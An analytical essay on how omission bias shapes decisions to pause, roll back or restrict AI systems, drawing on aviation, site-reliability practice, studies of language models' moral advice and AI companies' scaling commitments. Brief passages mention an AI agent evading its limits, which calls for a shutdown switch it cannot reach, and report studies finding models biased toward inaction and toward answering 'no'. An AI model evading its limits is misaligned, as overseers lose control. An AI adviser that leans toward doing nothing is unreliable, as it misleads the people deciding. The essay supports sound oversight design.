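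The pilots show that a written trigger is not enough. Most airlines had one, but crews usually ignored it. Pilots considered the criteria unrealistic, and managers showed little interest in enforcing them. Blajev and Curtis suggest letting crews vary a trigger within limits the airline sets beforehand. A rule might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, but allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway if the crew agrees before descending. An AI company could likewise tolerate more complaints after a large launch, provided someone sets the higher limit before the launch.

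They also want airlines to follow up on every unstable approach that ends in a landing, without punishment. An AI company that reviewed every trigger it overrode would build a record of its decisions to continue. Outsiders now lack such a record.

The harm from false alarms depends on how often sound releases set off the trigger. Suppose that 1 per cent of releases have a harmful fault, and that the trigger fires for 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 releases, 90 faulty ones and 495 sound ones would set it off, so the chance of a fault after an alarm is 90/585, or 15 per cent. That is just enough to justify a one-day pause even if the company learns nothing from it. If the trigger fires for 10 per cent of sound releases, the chance falls to 8 per cent, and a one-day pause is worthwhile only if the company learns something from it. A company can do this calculation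 before launch and adjust the trigger.

### Rolling back before anyone knows the cause

Software engineers have learned to act early in an incident, before anyone understands the problem. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, recommends preparing measures that work against many kinds of fault. The rollback, which Google Cloud calls an engineer's "fire extinguisher", is probably the most common. Mace also proposes that teams judge themselves by how soon users stop suffering rather than how soon engineers repair the fault.

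In the running example, leaving a faulty system running during three days of diagnosis would do 30 units of harm. A rollback also does less harm than a pause, because users get the earlier version instead of nothing. If a rollback does 0.1 units of harm a day and reversing it adds 0.2, the threshold for a one-day rollback is 3 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a pause.

Support for this approach comes from engineers' experience, including their failures, and not from controlled trials. In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 during which engineers tried a risky way to reduce load and caused further failures. They conclude that a remedy should be no riskier than the outage warrants. Mace warns that far too many teams discover during an outage that their rollback is unsafe, and adds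 that engineers still need to know roughly what kind of failure they face.

Rolling back an AI model may also remove recent protections against misuse, and it does not undo anything an agent has already done on other people's computers. The company should save the faulty version and its logs before rolling back, or it may destroy the evidence it needs to find the cause of the fault.

### Letting software order the halt

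An automatic rollback makes halting the default because software stops the system when it detects a preset signal. Nobody has to overcome a reluctance to act or take the blame for giving the order.

Walcer and colleagues recommend automation where a clear signal identifies the failure. Their example is a network failure in March 2023 that lasted six days and affected an estimated 70 per cent of services to some degree. They write that in such cases engineers could sometimes apply the automatic remedy first and look for the cause once users are no longer affected.

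*AIR* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents. Its software monitors an agent for events that match written rules, guides the agent through containing the damage and recovering, and then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. Its developers built response rules for three types of agent and reported strong results. Because the agent helps to contain its own incident, the design seems suited to accidents, such as deleting the wrong file, but an agent that is evading its limits requires a shutdown switch that it cannot access.

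False alarms matter more here because software can halt thousands of tasks a day. Short halts are especially wasteful when restarting causes large losses. Stopping the whole system for an hour loses less than 0.02 units of service, but restarting it loses a full unit, and the halt prevents at most about 0.4 units of steadily accumulating harm. The halt would not be justified even if a fault were certain, unless the company learned something during the hour or prevented a sudden harm. Automatic halts therefore make most sense where restarting loses almost nothing, as with a single agent's task.

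Attackers who learn what the signal is could also trigger it. The mechanism itself can fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. This is a reason to test recovery tools fully before an emergency, as Walcer and colleagues advise.

### Permission that runs out

If a system's permission to run lapses each week unless a manager renews it, stopping is also the default, and unlike an automatic rollback, the stop does not need an alarm to trigger it. This may fail, though, because defaults do not always change what people choose, and after bad news a manager may see signing the renewal as decisive action.

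Aviation suggests another way renewal could help. Blajev and Curtis distinguish calls that a pilot must make aloud on every approach from calls that she makes only if something is wrong. When nobody makes a conditional call, all may be well, or the pilot may have missed the problem or been afraid to mention it. When a compulsory call is missing, the other pilot knows at once that something is wrong. A missing signature on a weekly renewal would similarly show that nobody had checked the system that week.

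They also prefer statements of fact to judgments, because facts leave less room for interpretation and for deference to a senior colleague. On a renewal form, signers could record the number of unresolved warnings and the current estimate of *p* as well as their approval. This might make signing feel less like a bold decision to continue, though nobody appears to have tested it.

If managers forget 2 per cent of weekly renewals, the system will stop needlessly about once a year, losing 1.4 units if restoring it takes a day. The greater danger is that by the fiftieth week the manager will sign without reading. Making permissions last longer in quiet periods and shorter after a warning would reduce that risk.

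### Stop authority for junior staff

The first person to see a problem is often an engineer on night duty who would normally need a manager's approval to halt a product. Mace wants emergency controls so safe and simple that any engineer on call would use them on the slightest suspicion that they might help.

In the pilots' survey, 56 per cent of those who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. Pilots who landed were also more likely to say that the cockpit's authority structure had inhibited them. More dangerous approaches probably produced more prompts, so the gap overstates the effect of speaking up, but it is large enough to suggest that rank keeps some people quiet.

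Formal authority to stop a system will achieve little if the engineer suffers for a false alarm. In DeScioli and colleagues' game, the threat of a fine made people more likely to let the clock run out. A company that wants its junior staff to stop systems must not punish reasonable false alarms, and the staff have to believe that it won't.

The number of people who can stop the system also matters. If 20 employees each have a 1 per cent chance per day of needlessly stopping a sound system, somebody will stop it on 18 per cent of days. Each stop loses 1.4 units, so the average loss is about 0.25 units a day, more than half the loss from leaving the system off permanently. A company could let only whoever is on duty stop the system, or let junior staff switch off a risky function while the rest of the product keeps running.

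### Limiting access

Companies rarely have to choose between a full service and none. Mace lists several partial measures, including offering a reduced service, blocking a harmful user and isolating the affected part. For an AI model, the equivalents might be cutting off its internet access, refusing requests about hacking or serving only verified customers.

Suppose limiting access prevents 70 per cent of the harm, loses 0.1 units a day and needs no restart. The table gives the expected loss over ten days.

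| Probability of a fault | Continue | Limit access | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 7 | 5 |

On these figures, limiting access is the best choice between about 1.4 and 13 per cent, so a company that does so at 8 per cent is right, even though it may look as if it is avoiding a hard decision. A false alarm loses 1 unit instead of 5 and affects fewer customers, so a manager averse to causing harm should find limited access easier to order.

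The same ease could be a problem, because a manager who has limited access may feel that she has done enough. The 70 per cent may also be a guess, so the company has to check that the limits work. If they prevent only 20 per cent of the harm and the probability of a fault is 10 per cent, limiting access loses 9 units, while a pause still loses 5.

Several European countries adopted a partial measure of this kind. After the suspensions, they limited AstraZeneca's vaccine to older people, who seemed less likely to suffer the clots and were more likely to die of COVID-19.

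### Asking an AI model whether to halt

Language models showed stronger omission bias than people in a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, which matters for an incident team tempted to ask a model for advice. The study compared the answers of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with those of 285 Americans. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

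The effect was large in dilemmas about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it did not. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

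The bias probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed the two biases, while a version without this training did not. People who rate a chatbot's answers may prefer cautious ones.

Newer models still show some omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of questions in which doing nothing led to opposite results. For example, a model might advise a patient not to arrange an operation, but also not to cancel the same operation if it was already scheduled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 advised doing nothing in both versions of 18 per cent of the pairs, and Grok 4.3 did so in 12 per cent. Rates ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-4o to 55 per cent for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. They would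 probably be lower in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. None of the 13 models was as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra.

They also tried four ways of prompting eight of the models. The table gives the average results.

| Prompt | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
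| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, then argue the opposite | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the default reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Asking a model to imagine the reversed default nearly doubled the rate of omission bias, though it seems like an obvious remedy. Lee and colleagues suggest that asking for a tentative answer first leads a model to defend an early preference for inaction. The two prompts that reduced the bias also produced more cases of the opposite error, in which the model advised action both times.

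In their measure, inaction always meant answering "no", so a model that merely favoured the word would appear to have omission bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that this is a serious possibility. The study ran 1.35 million trials with ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning leaned heavily towards "no", almost entirely because of the word itself and its position in the list of answers. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed balanced when the question was reversed, but further tests revealed a preference for giving an affirmative verdict. Every version of every model showed some bias of this kind, though all the effects were small for Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning.

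"Should we pause the model, yes or no?" is therefore a poor question to ask an AI adviser. A team could also ask whether to cancel a pause already scheduled for that evening, and disregard the advice if the two answers conflict. It could let the adviser state its decision in its own words, since Huang found that decisions stated this way agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales. Better still, it could ask for estimates of the probability of harm, the severity of that harm and the cost of pausing, and compare them with a threshold the company set before the incident.

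Nobody has shown that the bias carries over from moral dilemmas to decisions about halting AI systems, and Maier told Dolan that the study did not examine whether people follow the models' advice. Whether people follow it no longer matters when a model acts without a person in between. *AIR* also explores having a language model write the response rules from general requirements. If that model is biased toward inaction, it could set the triggers too high before any incident begins, and the software would then apply them as written.

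## Scaling commitments that settle the decision in advance

A *scaling commitment* is a developer's published promise to stop or add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. The developer makes it before any such model exists, and it covers a larger decision than a written trigger, which helps a team respond to one faulty system.

### How an early promise is meant to work

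An executive who sets a threshold years ahead has no popular product to withdraw and no launch date to miss, so she is more likely to choose the neutral threshold (4 per cent in the running example) than she would be once the model was in use. As with a written trigger, the promise also means that halting only follows the rule, so the choice she will have to defend is carrying on, which would break the company's word.

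The running example shows how strong this second effect has to be. Suppose a warning arrives at exactly 4 per cent. Continuing has an expected harm of 4 units and pausing loses 4, but an executive with an action weight of 2 counts the pause as 8. She will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost her at least another 4 units, for instance in lost trust. In general, the penalty for breaking a promise to halt at the neutral threshold must be at least

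(*w* − 1) × *C*,

where *w* is her action weight and *C* is the true loss from halting. If halting loses 40 units instead of 4, the penalty has to be 40 as well. The embarrassment of breaking a promise probably does not grow tenfold too, so a promise strong enough to produce a two-week pause may be too weak to produce a halt of a year.

A rule set early may no longer fit the facts when it applies. If a company sets its threshold at 4 per cent and a rival then catches up, so that a pause would lose 12 units instead of 4, the right threshold rises to 12 per cent. At a probability of 6 per cent, a company that keeps its promise loses 12 units to avoid an expected harm of 6, whereas an executive free to decide would rightly continue. But with an action weight of 2, she would also continue at 20 per cent, where the expected harm is 20 units and keeping the promise would have been better. Early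 promises make most sense where the bias is likely to be larger than the error in the forecast, though for AI both could be large.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. From October 2024, Anthropic also had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects board members.

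In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, according to Semafor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For example, a developer whose model could help people make biological weapons should make "a strong argument" that neither use nor theft of the model will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It makes some further commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It calls the goals in its own safety plan "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

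Anthropic argued that the risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That may well be true, but Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An early promise is meant to hold even when competition makes it hard to keep, and Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it could have made the original promise conditional on their behaviour.

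By May 2026, three smaller revisions had followed. In one, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. Someone at the company now has to choose a pause and defend it, whereas the first policy required one if the company was not ready.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises the first version as limiting deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

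When OpenAI announced that version, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

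These conditions make it hard for OpenAI to back away from its commitments quietly. However, once a dangerous system is on the market, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk. The last condition only requires OpenAI to be more careful than the careless rival, so the least careful developer could determine how careful the others are.

Critics doubt that the rest of the framework binds OpenAI very tightly. One objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that, for safeguards against misuse, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Coggins and colleagues compared what the document permits with what it claims, and concluded that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025).

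Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It relies on tests that should give a warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level". If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or test the model more closely. The 2025 versions also require developers to write a safety case, an argument that the risks are acceptable, which a governance body inside the company must approve before release. Google has warned that one developer's security measures do much less good if others do not adopt them.

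All three companies and 13 others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. The text made no exception for companies whose rivals continued development or deployment, but it gave nobody the power to enforce the commitments.

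| Commitment | If safeguards are not ready | Who must show what | Who decides | How the promise can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–2025 | Development and deployment pause | Anthropic, that the model is below the threshold or the safeguards suffice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves a new version |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | No automatic halt | Anthropic, its reasons for continuing, in regular risk reports | Anthropic | New version, with a public log of changes |
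| OpenAI, 2025 | No release at High, no further development at Critical | Staff, that the safeguards are sufficient | Company leaders, on internal advice | New version, or an adjustment to a rival's release |
| Google DeepMind, 2024–2025 | A hold, or closer testing | Developers, that the risks are acceptable | Internal governance body | New version |
| Seoul, 2024 | In the extreme, no development or deployment | Each company, against thresholds it sets itself | Each company | No agreed procedure |

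In every row, the company that would lose money by halting also judges whether it has to. GovAI notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that does not follow its own framework, and requires the developer to publish its reasons for any material change to it. This discourages companies from breaking their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Much of what they promise also remains voluntary. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for the EU's AI Act, that it will keep developing the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

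### Treating doubt as a reason to halt

OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because, after a few days of tests, it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the Critical level of hacking ability. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal.

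OpenAI isolated its test environments and limited Astra's access to networks and tools. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), it also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. The pause may have been partial because the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model only until it had specified adequate safeguards.

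A company could instead require proof of danger before it halts anything. To compare the two rules, suppose that a Critical model without extra safeguards has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and that halting the unsafe work prevents this harm but loses 4 units. If the probability that the model is Critical is *q*, continuing has an expected harm of 20*q* units, so halting is the better choice when *q* is above 20 per cent. OpenAI gave no figure for "cannot rule out", so the table assumes that the doubt rule halts work when *q* is above 5 per cent. The proof rule halts it only when *q* is above 95 per cent.

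| Probability that the model is Critical | Expected harm from continuing | Loss from halting | Doubt rule | Proof rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 4 | Continue | Continue |
| 10% | 2 | 4 | Halt (wrong) | Continue |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | Halt | Continue (wrong) |
| 90% | 18 | 4 | Halt | Continue (wrong) |

Following the doubt rule never wastes more than 3 units, while following the proof rule can waste almost 15. But if halting lost 30 units, it would not be worthwhile even for a model that was certainly Critical, and the doubt rule would be wrong every time it applied. A low standard of evidence is therefore much better suited to a response that loses little, such as moving work to a more secure environment, than to stopping a company's research.

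The two rules also give managers different reasons to test their models. Under a proof rule, work continues after an inconclusive test, so a manager who wants to launch a model may prefer not to test it thoroughly. Under a doubt rule, the model stays restricted until someone is willing to declare it safe, so she needs a convincing result.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, according to *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026), so a rule requiring proof before restrictions would have delayed them by 25 days. But one case can't show how often such doubts will prove justified. Even so, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported the same day that a broad release was coming soon, with the model's full power available only to a limited group of testers.

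Rules that require a company to halt whenever it is in doubt may become harder to keep as models improve. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out" its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic cited the behaviour of rivals, but a company bound by such a rule will be under strong pressure to change it once doubt becomes constant.

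### Waiting periods and a pace set by law

A waiting period applies whether or not anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. Because the new model has not yet started this work, nobody has to order a halt, so omission bias favours keeping the rule.

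The waits also add up. If three generations in a row each wait 14 days before helping to build the next, the third starts its research up to six weeks later than it otherwise would. The delay may be shorter because people and older models keep working during the waits.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the gap between that range and Anthropic's own 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors to keep pace. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reported that Amodei called the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer. His position is consistent, since a voluntary wait delays only Anthropic and a legal one would also delay its American rivals, but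 the wait Anthropic adopted is still less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends.

Around the time it delayed pretraining, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved. Amodei reported that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

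The waiting period is one of five parts of Amodei's proposed law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The last part addresses the pace of development, and would stop models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. An earlier Anthropic proposal, described by The Decoder, included a system for assigning evaluators so that companies could not choose the most lenient ones.

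Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release or training run that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. The release or run would presumably go ahead unless an official stopped it, so omission bias would incline officials to let it proceed. If the law instead required approval before release, as it does for medicines, the same bias would incline them to leave the model unapproved.

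Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and the burden of proof would fall on the developer, which would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

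But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the statement does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A score leaves less room for argument than a subjective assessment, but it is unclear what score would indicate that a model is dangerous. The companies would need to agree on a number for the commitment to settle any decision in advance.

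OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and that its September pause had "a real competitive cost". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

### Whether slowing down is enough

In his essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In effect, this applies a rule requiring proof of danger to the whole technology, so development continues by default.

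Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, argues for reversing the burden of proof, so that nobody builds existentially dangerous AI until they know with high confidence how to do it safely. He doubts this knowledge is only a year or two away. A slowdown would have to last many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

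Much of this disagreement is about how China would respond to an American pause. If China would negotiate, refusing to pause loses the best chance of a safe outcome. If it would use the time to catch up, a pause shrinks the lead that would let the United States slow down later. Neither essay can settle that question, although Lifland's plan at least includes a way to reverse course if he is wrong.

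Lifland also estimated that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from a model with very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

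The six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect on this measure. Lifland's model implies that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. But Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment, so the delay is better judged by what Anthropic achieves in those six weeks than by its length.

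Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that lack adequate safeguards. He thinks decisions to block particular models will inevitably involve contested judgments, given the present state of risk assessment. A limit on computing power requires less judgment. He still supports letting the government block models, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their activities in the public interest.

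Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei starts from the claim that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, without arguing for it. He also criticises what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic builds leading models and hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices. He argues that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well, and that Anthropic's standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate". This is a serious problem for any promise that a company makes as an example to others, because even if every developer copied the 14-day wait, none would have to wait longer than that.

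The two men agree that obeying a federal AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. If it did, a company that had met the legal minimum would have less reason to halt when it saw a danger the law did not cover.

### Where the reluctance to act would go

A commitment counters omission bias best when work stops unless somebody acts to continue it and gives reasons. OpenAI's treatment of Astra comes close to this. Anthropic's current policy is weaker. It requires the company to explain its decisions in a risk report every three to six months, but work can continue even if the explanation is unconvincing. The reports may still help, since managers who have to justify in writing why work should continue will find it harder to overlook a warning.

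A waiting period postpones the problem until it ends, when someone must act to extend it, as with a pause that restarts automatically. The pretraining delay has a similar weakness, since training seems set to begin in January unless someone objects. If Anthropic had promised to begin only once an outside evaluator was satisfied, a manager's reluctance to speak up would prolong the delay instead. But an evaluator who fears blame might never approve a safe model.

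Companies can also avoid halting by changing the rule. Omission bias may do little to prevent this, even though amending a policy is an act, because the harm from an amendment is remote and indirect. Baron and Ritov's work suggests that people are much less averse to causing harm indirectly than directly. Revision can also become normal. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, although most of the changes were minor.

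One remedy would be to let stricter rules take effect at once but delay any weaker rule for, say, six months. Managers who voted to weaken a threshold could not then use the change to release the model in front of them. The company would have to keep a bad rule for six months, which could hurt it commercially if a rival was close behind. Nobody appears to have tried this, but it would restore some of the distance from commercial pressure that makes an early promise useful.

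### Promises under pressure

Anthropic has changed its commitments several times in ways that made them easier to keep. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security standard had to stop. Either change may have been sensible, but the second came only eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

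There is also evidence of companies keeping their promises. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined that the model required them. OpenAI tightened its controls in June 2026, when its models approached the highest level of biological risk, and did so again for Astra. Each time, the company could comply by adding safeguards or accepting a short delay. Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have required a long halt while rivals carried on. One would expect this pattern if the penalty for breaking a promise stays about the same as keeping it becomes more burdensome. However, ordinary self-interest would produce the same pattern without any omission bias.

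A company may also restrain itself when no promise requires it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Under the February policy, its plans for that threshold were ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of AI development and risk reports with outside review, but not a halt. Within weeks, Anthropic nevertheless announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. These steps did put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but it chose their length when it already knew how close its rivals were.
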